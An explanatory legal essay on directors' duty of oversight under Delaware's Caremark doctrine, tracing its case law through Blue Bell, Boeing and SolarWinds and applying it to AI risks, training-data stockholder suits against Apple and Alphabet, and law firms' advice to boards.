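# Director liability for failing to oversee AI risk under Delaware's Caremark doctrine

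## How Delaware's duty of oversight works

The duty of oversight in Delaware corporate law requires a company's directors to try in good faith to set up a way for the board to learn of serious risks, and to respond to what they learn. Lawyers also call it the Caremark duty, after the 1996 case that gave it its modern form. Stockholders have invoked it in cases about contaminated ice cream, air crashes and sexual harassment, and lawyers now ask whether it could apply to directors who neglect the risks of artificial intelligence. In practice, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job, and most of the law concerns how a stockholder can show that.

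### Why Delaware, and what directors owe

An American company chooses which state to incorporate in, and that state's law governs relations between its directors and stockholders wherever it does business. Delaware's law governs most large American corporations, as the law firm Skadden notes in *‘Mission Critical’ Issues and ‘Red Flags’* (2022). Disputes go to the Court of Chancery, where judges sit without juries, and on appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court. Other states have been urging companies to reincorporate elsewhere, arguing that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors. In *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026), Skadden cites that campaign as one reason the latest oversight ruling matters.

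Directors are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act for the benefit of the company and its stockholders. They owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* defines care as the care a reasonably prudent person would use in the same position. Loyalty means acting in good faith and reasonably believing that one's actions serve the company.

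The duty of care, read literally, would expose directors to lawsuits over every decision that went wrong. Delaware prevents this in two ways. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis and in good faith, and do not second-guess the result. Delaware also lets a company's charter include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Neither protects a director who acted in bad faith. McLaughlin (2006) points out in *Good Faith* that directors must also have acted in good faith to receive indemnification, which is the company's payment of their legal bills. A plaintiff who wants money from a director personally therefore has to show that the director did not act in good faith.

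### Who may bring the claim

When a board's neglect costs a company money, the company is the injured party and owns the claim. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn began from this point in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Two crashes had killed everyone on board, but the only victims under corporate law were Boeing and its stockholders. A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf brings a derivative suit, and any recovery goes to the company.

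Boards decide whether companies sue, but in an oversight case the board would have to sue its own members. A stockholder must therefore either ask the board to act (known as making a demand) or show that asking would be futile. The court's rules require particular facts to show futility, whereas general accusations are enough in an ordinary complaint. The stockholder usually tries to show that more than half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability, and the court assesses each director separately.

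Stockholders must do all this before discovery, when each side can force the other to hand over documents and testify. In June 2025, Zurn refused to let stockholders in a second Boeing suit use even documents the parties had already exchanged in a parallel federal case, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility*. Stockholders must therefore rely mainly on what they can get through a Section 220 request, a demand to inspect company records.

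Few oversight cases get past a motion to dismiss. According to Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, perhaps the first against a director of a public company to reach trial did so on 16 July 2025, with directors and officers of Meta as defendants. Nearly everything known about the duty therefore comes from rulings on motions to dismiss, in which the judge assumes that the stockholder's specific allegations are true. The accounts below may therefore rest on allegations that were never proven.

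### Caremark and Stone v. Ritter

The Caremark case concerned a health-care company whose employees had broken the law. In approving a settlement, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors could be liable for what they had failed to notice, but only after "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. He called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Chief Justice Strine (2019) quoted that phrase 23 years later in *Marchand v. Barnhill*.

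The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the *Caremark* standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006). A bank had paid $50 million in fines after its employees failed to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, a federal law against money laundering. The court affirmed the dismissal of a suit against fifteen of the bank's present and former directors. The employees' violations did not make the directors liable, because the board had approved policies, put procedures in place and received periodic reports.

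The court described two ways directors can breach the duty. They can utterly fail to put any reporting system in place, or they can have a system and consciously fail to monitor it. The second usually means that they received a red flag, a warning clear enough that ignoring it suggests bad faith, and did nothing. In both cases, the directors must have known that they were not fulfilling their duties.

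*Stone* also placed the duty of oversight under the duty of loyalty. The plaintiffs in the original Caremark case had alleged a breach of the duty of care, as the law firm Morris James notes. The court in *Stone* held that good faith is a "subsidiary element" of loyalty, so a director who knowingly neglects oversight is disloyal even if he takes no bribe and has no conflict of interest. An exculpation clause does not cover disloyalty, so the change put directors' own money at risk, at least in principle.

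Treating oversight failures as disloyalty rather than carelessness makes claims much harder for plaintiffs to prove. A claim of carelessness requires only conduct that fell below a standard, whereas a claim of disloyalty requires proof of what was in the directors' minds. Directors can therefore be slow, credulous and badly organised without being liable. Zurn (2026) restated in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that even gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law means something close to recklessness, is not enough.

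### Marchand v. Barnhill

For some years after *Stone*, it was unclear whether any board could fail this test. The case against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made little besides ice cream, showed that one could. Blue Bell was privately held, as the law firm Foley notes in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, so directors of private companies can face such suits too.

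According to the complaint, federal and state inspectors repeatedly found sanitation problems in Blue Bell's plants from 2009 onward, including condensation dripping into cartons, standing water, open tanks, and a spider and its web near the ingredients. Tests for listeria, a bacterium that can kill, came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Management received these reports, but the board's minutes contained nothing about them. In September 2014 the directors heard that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.

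On 13 February 2015, Texas health officials notified Blue Bell that its products had tested positive for listeria. The board met six days later and did not discuss listeria. It first discussed it on 25 February, two days after a limited recall had begun, and left the response to management. A month later, as the recall widened, the board passed a resolution expressing support for the chief executive and staff. By 20 April, Blue Bell had recalled all its products. Eight people had fallen ill, and three of them died. The company laid off more than a third of its workforce and, short of cash, took an investment that diluted its stockholders.

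The stockholder had asked for the company's records before suing, and the gaps in them gave him the evidence for his claim. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and set aside no regular time to discuss the subject. No rule or custom required management to pass safety reports to the board.

The directors answered that the company did have a monitoring system. It had manuals, it hired outside auditors, government inspectors visited regularly, and managers reported to the board on operations. The Court of Chancery had agreed, reasoning that the stockholder was complaining about how well the monitoring had worked, and that poor monitoring alone is not a breach of duty.

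Strine and the rest of the Supreme Court disagreed, because all of this was management's work. Food regulations govern how a company runs its plants and are "not typically directed at the board", so complying with them did not show whether any information reached the directors. The reports on operations were not enough either, because managers mention some operational matter at every board meeting of every company, and the duty would be "a chimera" if that satisfied it. Directors have wide discretion over what sort of system to build, but they must try to build a board-level system for the company's central compliance risks. Food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, a phrase now used for a risk so central to the business that the board itself must have a way of hearing about it.

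This standard of conduct is undemanding. The court asked whether the directors had made an effort, not whether they were good at their jobs or whether a better system would have caught the listeria. According to the complaint, they had made no effort.

The court reversed the dismissal and sent the case back so that the stockholder could have discovery and try to prove his allegations. It did not find anyone liable. Lawyers sometimes overstate the ruling. Thompson Coburn, for example, tells its clients in *Why ‘Mission-Critical’ Risks Create Liability for Corporate Directors* (2026) that the court held that the board had failed its duties.

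A separate claim in the same case, against two of Blue Bell's managers, depended on one director's impartiality. The stockholder needed to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of the board's fifteen votes, and the lower court found that he had done so for only seven. The Supreme Court also doubted the impartiality of a retired finance chief, whose vote was the eighth. He owed his whole career to the chief executive's family, which had also led the fundraising for a college building named after him.

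### Boeing, twice

The two Boeing cases are the closest this area of law has to a controlled experiment, because the company and the judge were the same but the board's process changed between the two cases.

The first case arose from the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software relied on a single faulty sensor and forced the plane's nose down. The complaint alleged that the board had arranged to receive information on most other matters but not on airplane safety. No committee had airplane safety in its charter. The audit committee handled risk in general but never mentioned the safety of the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding. Engineers' complaints went to an internal review body with no link to the board. According to three people in the room when the directors approved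 the new model in August 2011, no director asked how larger engines would affect the plane's safety.

After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week before writing to the board. His half-page email mentioned neither the software nor the lone sensor and assured the directors that the fleet was safe. When *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software from pilots, Muilenburg told the board that the article was false. Despite the fatal crash and a federal emergency directive, the directors opened no inquiry of their own. They treated the crash as an "anomaly", according to the ruling, which Skadden quotes. Zurn let the claim against the board proceed on both grounds, that the directors had no system for overseeing safety before the crash and that they ignored a red flag after it.

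Boeing's stockholders and directors then settled, and the company received $237.5 million. As part of the settlement, Boeing created a board committee for aerospace safety, agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and split the posts of chairman and chief executive.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts from the plug to reach defective rivets, then closed it without replacing the bolts or recording their removal. Federal regulators audited the company and listed 97 alleged instances of noncompliance, and stockholders sued again.

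This time the records weakened the stockholders' case. The board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and the new safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The stockholders filled ninety-five pages of their complaint with warnings from reports the directors had received, and argued that nearly every one was a red flag. Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. She reasoned that accepting the argument would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

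Her reasoning narrows what can count as a red flag. Many of the reports concerned an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic or defective parts from a supplier. She classed these as business risks, which directors may weigh as they see fit, although they may not choose to break a legal obligation. Other reports mentioned letters from the aviation regulator but did not describe their contents, so the stockholders could not show that the directors knew workers were failing to record the parts they removed, the lapse that led to the accident. The stockholders also did not show that reports of stray debris and poor control of tools were connected to the missing bolts.

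The hardest item for the defence was "stamping", in which employees certify a manufacturing step that they have not properly completed. According to a 2023 report to the audit committee, the problem had held steady since 2021 and the company's remedies had yet to produce meaningful improvement. Zurn did not regard this as a red flag either, because management was studying the causes, training staff and reporting back. On that reasoning, a board that knows of a persistent breach of the rules does not necessarily have to step in, as long as management has a plan and keeps the board informed of it. The stockholders also argued that the board had knowingly set production targets that the company could not meet lawfully, a version of a Massey claim. This argument also failed, because they identified no law that the targets broke.

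The opinion leaves open whether the risks directors ignore must be legal violations. Zurn first describes a red flag as a sign that the company was "violating the law or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", but elsewhere she quotes an earlier decision under which the ignored risks must be legal violations. A grave but lawful danger could meet the first test but would fail the second.

Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. The title of a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance gives one view: *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, treat it as a restatement of the traditional rule. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026) stress the court's deference to directors; their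 firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, represented the defendants. "Restatement" seems the better word for the principles, nearly all of which Zurn took from earlier cases. It does not fit the court's treatment of stamping, which future defendants will surely cite. The committee and the reports that defeated the second suit came largely from the settlement of the first.

### Officers

*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) was the first Delaware decision to hold expressly that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Stockholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, had ignored red flags about sexual harassment at the company and had committed harassment himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster refused to dismiss the claim, reasoning in part that information can reach a board in time only if the officers who run the company from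 day to day pass it on.

But on 1 March 2023, Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, Goodwin (2023) reports. Because the directors no longer faced likely liability, they could decide whether the company should sue Fairhurst, and the whole suit ended on that ground, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). The claims against Boeing's officers failed for the same reason in 2026. In 2021 they had failed even though the claim against the directors went ahead, because Zurn held that the stockholders had not shown that the board was incapable of pursuing the officers. Officers owe the duty, but a stockholder who wants to enforce it against them must usually show that the board cannot judge that claim impartially.

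### The test as a series of questions

Anyone can put the following questions to a particular risk at a particular company.

1. Is the risk central to the business? Thompson Coburn suggests asking whether the company could operate lawfully without actively monitoring it. If it could not, the risk is probably mission-critical.
2. Does a law or regulation bear on it? If not, a court will probably call it a business risk. A 2022 ruling on the hack of the software company SolarWinds, which Zurn quotes, observed that no Delaware case had yet imposed oversight liability for failing to monitor business risk alone.
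3. Did the board try to set up a way of hearing about it, such as a committee, a regular place on the agenda or reports that management had to deliver? If it made no effort at all, the stockholder does not need a red flag.
4. If there was a system, did a warning reach the directors themselves, and did it point clearly to lawbreaking or, on the broader of Zurn's two formulations, to serious harm ahead?
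5. Did the directors knowingly do nothing? A late, clumsy or unsuccessful response is still a response.
6. Was the harm that followed the kind of harm that the warning concerned? Debevoise, in *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), lists this close relation among the things that a stockholder must show.
7. Can a stockholder support the answers with specific facts, before discovery, for more than half of the directors?

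## Which AI risks the duty covers

Delaware courts ask what went wrong, whether it was illegal and what the directors knew, and they have no separate category for AI risk. The same software can therefore fall within the duty of oversight at one company and outside it at another. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI as of 14 May 2026. Predictions about such a ruling have to rest on cases about hacking, pharmacies, privacy and insurance.

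### Business risk, compliance risk and knowing lawbreaking

Directors whose company spends heavily on an AI product that nobody buys have taken a business risk, and Delaware judges almost never hold directors liable for such risks. Skadden's *Caremark Developments* describes a typical case from 2023. ProAssurance, a holding company for insurers, had set aside too little money to cover claims, and stockholders accused the board of ignoring the dangers of large new accounts. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because weighing such risks is a board's ordinary work and a bad result does not show bad faith. Directors who overpaid for computing power or chose the wrong model could make the same defence.

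The duty of oversight covers legal-compliance risks, such as an AI product that sells well but, unknown to the directors, screens job applicants in a way that violates discrimination law. The violation alone does not make the directors liable. A 2024 ruling on Walgreens, also described by Skadden, concerned a fault in ordinary software. The chain's pharmacy system made it hard to dispense fewer than five insulin pens, the number in a manufacturer's box, which led to early refills paid for by government health programmes. The Justice Department investigated, the audit committee met many times, and the board had the system changed. Stockholders complained that the board should have acted sooner. The court dismissed the case because directors must oversee the company in good faith but need not adopt the particular system a plaintiff would have preferred.

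If the directors learned that the screening tool was illegal and kept it because a lawful one would cost more, they would face a Massey claim, named after a case about the coal company Massey Energy in which the court observed that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Directors may not choose to break the law because they expect the profit to exceed the fine. Facebook, for example, had promised the Federal Trade Commission that it would end certain privacy practices, and stockholders alleged that it kept trading access to users' data. The court let that claim proceed in 2023, and the case reached trial in July 2025.

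Few directors record a decision to break the law, so courts allow stockholders to infer one from a pattern of conduct. In a 2023 case about Walmart's opioid sales, the court found it reasonable to infer that the directors had knowingly left the company out of compliance with a Drug Enforcement Administration settlement to save money. A stockholder might support a similar inference about an AI company's directors if its engineers reported that a model had been trained on unlawfully obtained data, and the directors launched it on time when retraining would have caused a delay.

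Skadden sorts recent cases into business risk and Massey claims, a grouping that does not separate failure to monitor from knowing lawbreaking. Robert Rhee, a law professor, does separate them. His October 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *A Theory of Corporate Bad Faith*, lists four forms of corporate bad faith, each a distinct theory of the case: intentional misconduct, knowing violation of law, violation of the duty of oversight, and corporate waste. Both Massey and oversight claims depend on the directors' state of mind, which courts have to infer from outside evidence, as *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) explains for oversight claims. A stockholder with an oversight claim can point to a subject that is missing from the board's minutes, but one with a Massey claim needs some sign that the directors knew of the illegality. Careful minutes about an AI system's legal problems therefore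 protect a board that acts on those problems, but help prove a Massey claim against one that does not.

### The SolarWinds ruling

The harder cases involve risks that could ruin a company but that no law requires it to control. SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its main product, affecting up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon. Its shares lost almost 40% of their value. Until November 2019, a password in use at the company was "solarwinds123". The full board did not discuss cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the discovery. Of the two committees responsible for cybersecurity, one received a single briefing, in February 2019, and never held the follow-up session it had tentatively scheduled.

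In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity is mission critical for online service providers, whose customers must give them access to their own systems. He dismissed the suit because the stockholders had not identified any law that SolarWinds broke and had not shown bad faith by its directors. The Securities and Exchange Commission guidance they cited concerned what companies must disclose, not how they must protect their networks, and the stock exchange's cybersecurity guide was not binding. The board had a reporting system, though a poor one, because it had assigned cybersecurity to two functioning committees. Nobody had told the directors about the password, so they could not have ignored it in bad faith. Glasscock thought the committees' conduct was "far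 from ideal" in hindsight but showed only carelessness.

The judge in the SolarWinds case also doubted that directors should be liable for a crime committed against their own company. In most successful oversight cases, the company itself broke the law, so the court could connect the board's inaction to the harm. SolarWinds was the victim, as Marriott had been in a 2021 case about a data breach.

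In this decision, Glasscock left open whether directors can be liable for failing to oversee business risk when the failure violates no law. He could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors handled a business risk in such bad faith that they would be liable, but he found that this case fell short on any view. Lawyers sometimes overstate the ruling. Eichenberger, Rotenberg and Sabatier, for example, tell directors in *Artificial Intelligence* that the ruling makes such a failure actionable only if it violates the law. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), a short order that adopted Glasscock's reasons without adding any.

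The treatment of official guidance may matter most for AI. Governments and standards bodies have produced many voluntary frameworks for managing AI, such as the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. A board that ignores them may be unwise, but on Glasscock's reasoning, ignoring them does not amount to letting the company break the law.

### Three companies and the mission-critical label

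An insurer that sets premiums with a machine-learning model may be charging some racial groups more for the same cover. Pricing is central to an insurer's business, and American states prohibit unfairly discriminatory rates. A faulty model could repeat the violation in thousands of policies before anyone noticed. An insurer could hardly operate lawfully without watching for this, so the risk passes the test that Thompson Coburn proposes. The directors could reply that pricing is the kind of uncertain commercial judgment that the court protected in ProAssurance, that the model covers one small line of business, or that an existing compliance committee already reviews rates. The ProAssurance argument works for inaccurate prices but not for illegal ones, and the risk of illegal pricing is probably mission critical unless the model is marginal to the business. A board that hears regular reports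 on the model's profits but none on its legality would look rather like Blue Bell's, which heard about operations but not about listeria.

A retailer can lawfully sell goods without a chatbot, so if its customer-service chatbot gives wrong answers and has to be withdrawn, the money wasted is a business loss. Even financial disorder does not usually support an oversight claim. In a 2023 case that Segway brought against its former president, the court regarded more than $5 million of accounting discrepancies as too generic to be a red flag. The argument that the chatbot is a central risk is stronger if it becomes the main way customers place orders, or if it records conversations unlawfully. But illegality does not by itself make a risk central, and management can deal with a privacy violation in a minor customer channel without a board-level system. The risk of an oversight claim would be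 much greater for a pharmacy chain whose chatbot advised patients on prescriptions.

AI risk seems most naturally "mission critical" for a company whose main product is an AI model. Like Blue Bell with its ice cream, such a company depends almost entirely on one product. If customers let the model read their email or run commands on their computers, they also depend on it in the way that made cybersecurity mission critical at SolarWinds. In the first Boeing case, an audit committee that handled risk in general was not enough. Eichenberger and colleagues argue from this that a committee that handles "technology risk" in general may not be enough for an AI company.

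The argument against treating "the model" as a mission-critical risk is that it is too broad a subject. SolarWinds earned all its revenue from software, and its directors still won. A court would ask which danger the board neglected and which law applied to it. If the model is slow, expensive or unpopular, the risk is commercial. Copyright, privacy and discrimination laws create compliance risks, as do statutes aimed at frontier AI developers. Misuse is harder to classify, and no Delaware ruling settles how to treat it. If a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, the company has not necessarily broken any law, and its directors would cite Glasscock's doubts about liability for crimes by outsiders. But their position would be weaker than that of SolarWinds' directors, because their company's product would have supplied the means and someone else would have been the victim.

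### When AI does the monitoring

AI can also be part of the system that a board uses to meet its duty. Banks use machine learning to detect money laundering, and other companies use it to screen accounts, watch for intrusions and sort internal complaints. When software filters which problems reach managers and directors, the absence of a warning may mean that nothing is wrong or that the software missed a problem. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, discusses this issue in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, March 2026).

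Matera does not think this changes the legal standard. Directors do not have to understand how a model works, and they have not consciously ignored a warning if none appeared. Delaware's corporation statute also lets them rely in good faith on officers and outside experts. But that reliance has to be informed, and a board may lose the protection if it installs a monitoring system, leaves everything to the vendor and never asks again whether the system works.

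The argument's novel part concerns what Matera, in *Algorithmic Oversight*, calls second-order red flags, which are signs that the monitor itself has failed. For example, a bank's laundering detector might produce half as many alerts after an update while regulators' inquiries keep arriving. No alert identifies a crime, but the discrepancy is a reason to suspect that the alerts are unreliable. If the directors learn of it and do nothing, a court might infer that they consciously disregarded it. Matera's other possible signs include a gradual loss of accuracy and alert rates that stay flat without explanation.

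This is good advice, but it seems optimistic about plaintiffs' chances in court. Matera presents *Stone v. Ritter* as a case in which liability depended on directors' failure to respond to repeated violations, but the court there affirmed a dismissal. Five months after Matera's post, the second Boeing ruling narrowed what can count as a red flag. A falling alert rate is at least one step further from lawbreaking than the reports in that case. A stockholder would have a stronger case with a document in which someone told the directors plainly that the system was missing violations.

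### The suits over training data

Stockholders have also begun to sue over the books, videos and voices that companies used to train their models. One suit against Adobe, filed in California on 24 April 2026, accused its leaders of knowingly using pirated books (The D&O Diary, *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit*, 2026). A suit against Microsoft's leaders objected to their investing in OpenAI and supplying the computing infrastructure for its training (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *New copyright shareholder derivative suit v. Microsoft, its directors & officers*, 2026). By the same blog's count, the August suit over Apple was the fifth of its kind (*Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit*, 2026).

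Phil Rosen, a stockholder, brought the Apple case in federal court in California on 14 August 2026. His *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) accuses 14 current and former directors and officers of adopting "an unlawful business strategy". It alleges that Apple trained language models on Books3, a collection of about 196,640 pirated books, trained video models on clips taken from YouTube, and extracted voiceprints from recordings without the consent that Illinois law requires. The complaint's main theory is a Massey claim that the defendants knew the strategy was unlawful and pursued it anyway. It also alleges that they failed in their oversight by ignoring "blazing red flags" and lacking adequate controls. The other counts are for waste, partly because Apple bought back its own shares at allegedly inflated prices, and for misleading proxy statements, which stockholders receive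 before they vote.

Apple is a California corporation, so Delaware law does not govern its directors' duties. The difference could help Rosen. Under the California statute that the complaint quotes, an exculpation clause cannot protect directors who recklessly disregard a serious risk to the company, or whose inattention amounts to abdication, whereas Delaware requires bad faith. Apple's directors could therefore be held liable for conduct that would not make a Delaware board liable, and a ruling in this case would offer little guidance on the Caremark duty. The federal proxy count requires only negligence.

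Rosen still has to show that asking Apple's board to sue would have been futile, and the complaint is careless on points that matter. It says the board has eleven directors but names only eight. It attributes Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement to a case brought by music publishers, but Anthropic paid it to settle a case brought by authors. Its web address for Apple's proxy statement contains Adobe's stock ticker, which suggests that some of the text came from a document about Adobe.

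The best evidence of what the directors knew may be Apple's correspondence with its stockholders. In 2024 investment funds linked to the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, proposed a report on Apple's use of AI and objected to training on copyrighted works without consent. The board opposed this proposal and a similar one in 2025, so the subject had clearly come before it. In 2025 the board also told stockholders that Apple conducted a legal review of every component of its training data. If the lawyers warned against using Books3, the Massey claim becomes much stronger, but if they approved it, the directors can say they relied on counsel. The lawsuits against other AI companies, which the complaint also treats as red flags, are weaker evidence. In the SolarWinds case, Glasscock held that ignoring warnings addressed to a whole industry may be bad practice but does not show bad faith.

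Rosen and the same law firm sued Alphabet's leaders on 11 November 2026. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 74-page complaint, which alleges that Google trained its AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices. The complaint again alleges an unlawful business strategy, and Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* highlights the accompanying oversight theory. The claims are for breach of fiduciary duty, unjust enrichment and misleading proxy statements. Rosen wants damages, the return of executives' pay and changes to how the board oversees copyright and biometric privacy. Rosen also argues that Alphabet overpaid for $169.6 billion of its own shares because investors did not know the legal risks.

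In their *Complaint* against Google over its use of their art, Zhang, Andersen, Larson and colleagues (2024) identify Alphabet as a Delaware corporation. Unless Alphabet has since reincorporated elsewhere, Delaware law governs its directors' duties, even though a federal court in California is hearing the case. The complaint alleges that the defendants knew "or should have known", but the second alternative is too weak under Delaware law because it describes only carelessness. For the Massey theory, Rosen needs specific facts showing that directors knew Google was breaking the law. For the oversight theory, Rosen must show that they made no effort to monitor the legality of training data, or knowingly ignored a clear warning about it.

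It is hard to show that directors knew of a violation while courts are still deciding whether there was one. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a federal judge dismissed copyright claims over ten of Google's AI models and every claim against Alphabet, but let some claims against Google continue. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reports that in May 2026 another judge allowed authors to pursue Nvidia over the books in its training data. Neither ruling found that training was illegal. Rosen's emphasis on piracy therefore makes sense, because directors can know that a book was stolen without knowing whether a court will find the training illegal. There is no sign yet of a ruling on the Apple complaint, and Alphabet had not responded to the complaint against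 it by 29 November.

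## What law firms tell boards to monitor, and whether boards need AI experts

Directors have no Delaware ruling on AI to follow, so they depend on their lawyers' advice, much of which is public. Large law firms publish client memos, which are short public notes explaining legal developments. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance republishes many of these, usually naming the firm at the top. For example, one Latham & Watkins memo on AI and boards appeared both on JD Supra, as *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026), and on the Harvard forum. Publication on a university's site does not mean that a scholar has checked the law. New York University republished a Wachtell Lipton memo on AI but disclaims responsibility for its accuracy.

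The memos are also advertising. Skadden and Akin Gump label theirs as such, and Morrison Foerster's memo on AI oversight invites readers to an event at its Palo Alto office. The same firms defend directors in court, as Sullivan & Cromwell did in the second Boeing case. They have a reason to emphasize the risk of liability when selling governance advice and to play it down when defending directors. In 2023 Wachtell called board oversight of AI "a new imperative". After the Boeing dismissal, it wrote that liability is rare where a company monitors its main legal obligations and risks, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) records. Both statements can be true, but a director who reads only one could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

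Some memos get the law wrong. Giunta and Suvanto's *Board Oversight of AI* (2024) treats oversight as part of the duty of care, but *Stone v. Ritter* placed it under the duty of loyalty. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) joins the two forms of breach with "and", which implies that a stockholder must prove both. Either is enough, and a board that never set up a reporting system can hardly have failed to monitor it. Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* tells directors that courts have increasingly extended the doctrine to technology risks, but directors won *SolarWinds* and *Marriott*, the leading cases about hacking.

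### Wachtell, Skadden and Sullivan & Cromwell

In a 2023 Wachtell memo, Savitt, Veblen and colleagues link AI directly to Caremark. They write that if a company faces liability over AI, its board's practices will come under fierce scrutiny, so oversight should be "calibrated to AI's significance for each particular business". This fits the case law well, because the duty depends on how central a risk is to the company. But the memo is short and does not explain how a board should calibrate its oversight.

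Lipton's *Risk Management and the Board of Directors*, the firm's long guide of September 2025, adds little about AI. It mentions generative AI among the uncertainties facing companies, alongside severe weather and political polarisation. The introduction lists sustainability, cybersecurity and data privacy as topics for specific advice, but not AI. A board can still apply the guide's general advice to AI by learning about risks in "mission critical" areas, hearing regularly how managers are handling them and keeping a record of having done so.

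Skadden has published more about AI but discusses it separately from Caremark. Its February podcast, *As AI Evolves So Must Board Oversight* (2026), does not mention the doctrine. In it, Don Vieira, who heads the firm's technology policy practice, tells directors to learn where the company uses AI, which of those uses are regulated and what managers have done about the risks. He says audit committees have taken the lead at some companies. His remark that "if you're a regulated business, anything you do is regulated" resembles the distinction Delaware courts draw between compliance risk and business risk, though he does not use those terms.

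Another guest, Sumaiya Balbale, sits on the board of the restaurant chain Shake Shack. Its directors discuss AI within other topics from quarter to quarter rather than as a separate subject. That seems reasonable for a company that uses AI to forecast customer numbers and food orders, since a bad forecast loses sales but doesn't break the law. An insurer that set its prices with AI would be unwise to do the same.

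The most recent AI guidance in *The Informed Board* (2026), Skadden's newsletter for directors, is a September article on complying with conflicting state AI laws. In the same issue, a separate note on the Boeing ruling explains how hard it is to show bad faith but does not mention AI.

Sullivan & Cromwell also treats AI governance and Caremark separately. Its podcast *Key Considerations for Boards in AI Governance* (2024) advised boards to build a strong governance framework while the rules were still changing. *Frank Aquila and Julia Liu Author Agenda Article on Boards’ Role* (2025) describes an article that encouraged innovation within guardrails, and *Frank Aquila Authors Practical Law Article on Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) describes one about directors' own use of AI tools. The firm's descriptions of all three pieces don't mention Caremark. Its Boeing memo, by Nelles and colleagues,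 covers Caremark in detail but does not discuss AI.

Sullivan & Cromwell has also warned clients about AI that other people control. Its *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) describes an urgent meeting on 7 April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws. The firm told clients that the model posed risks for all companies, which implicitly includes those that use no AI.

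### Firms that apply Caremark to AI

Other firms connect the two subjects and give more detailed instructions. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* (March 2026) recommends starting with an inventory of the company's AI uses. Managers then rank each use by its risk, its legal classification and how much the business depends on it, and the board spends most of its time on the highest-ranked uses. The firm also recommends internal audits or independent assessments to check that the controls exist in practice. Debevoise's *AI and Board Oversight* (2025) is narrower and suggests periodic briefings on major AI projects in the company's core operations. That is closer to what the duty covers, although a board that hears only about core projects may miss an illegal hiring tool in a back office.

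Akin Gump worries that AI law is too patchy to give directors a minimum standard they can be sure of meeting, whereas audit committees have rules about their charters and members. This is a fair reason for directors to feel uneasy, but the lack of a clear standard may help them in court, as gaps in the law helped SolarWinds' directors. More usefully, the firm advises companies to screen suppliers for how they manage AI risk, forbid the uploading of confidential data to online tools, and check for unlawfully trained systems before buying another company.

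WilmerHale lawyers Lewis and Geltzer (2026) correctly write in *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* that boards must oversee mission-critical compliance risks, and add that AI risk is also reputational and strategic. The Caremark duty covers compliance risk much more clearly than the other two. In WilmerHale's *Board Oversight and Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis adds that boards which assess their governance and improve their AI literacy "will meet Delaware's oversight standards". Those steps can't guarantee that result, because a board that takes them can still ignore a warning.

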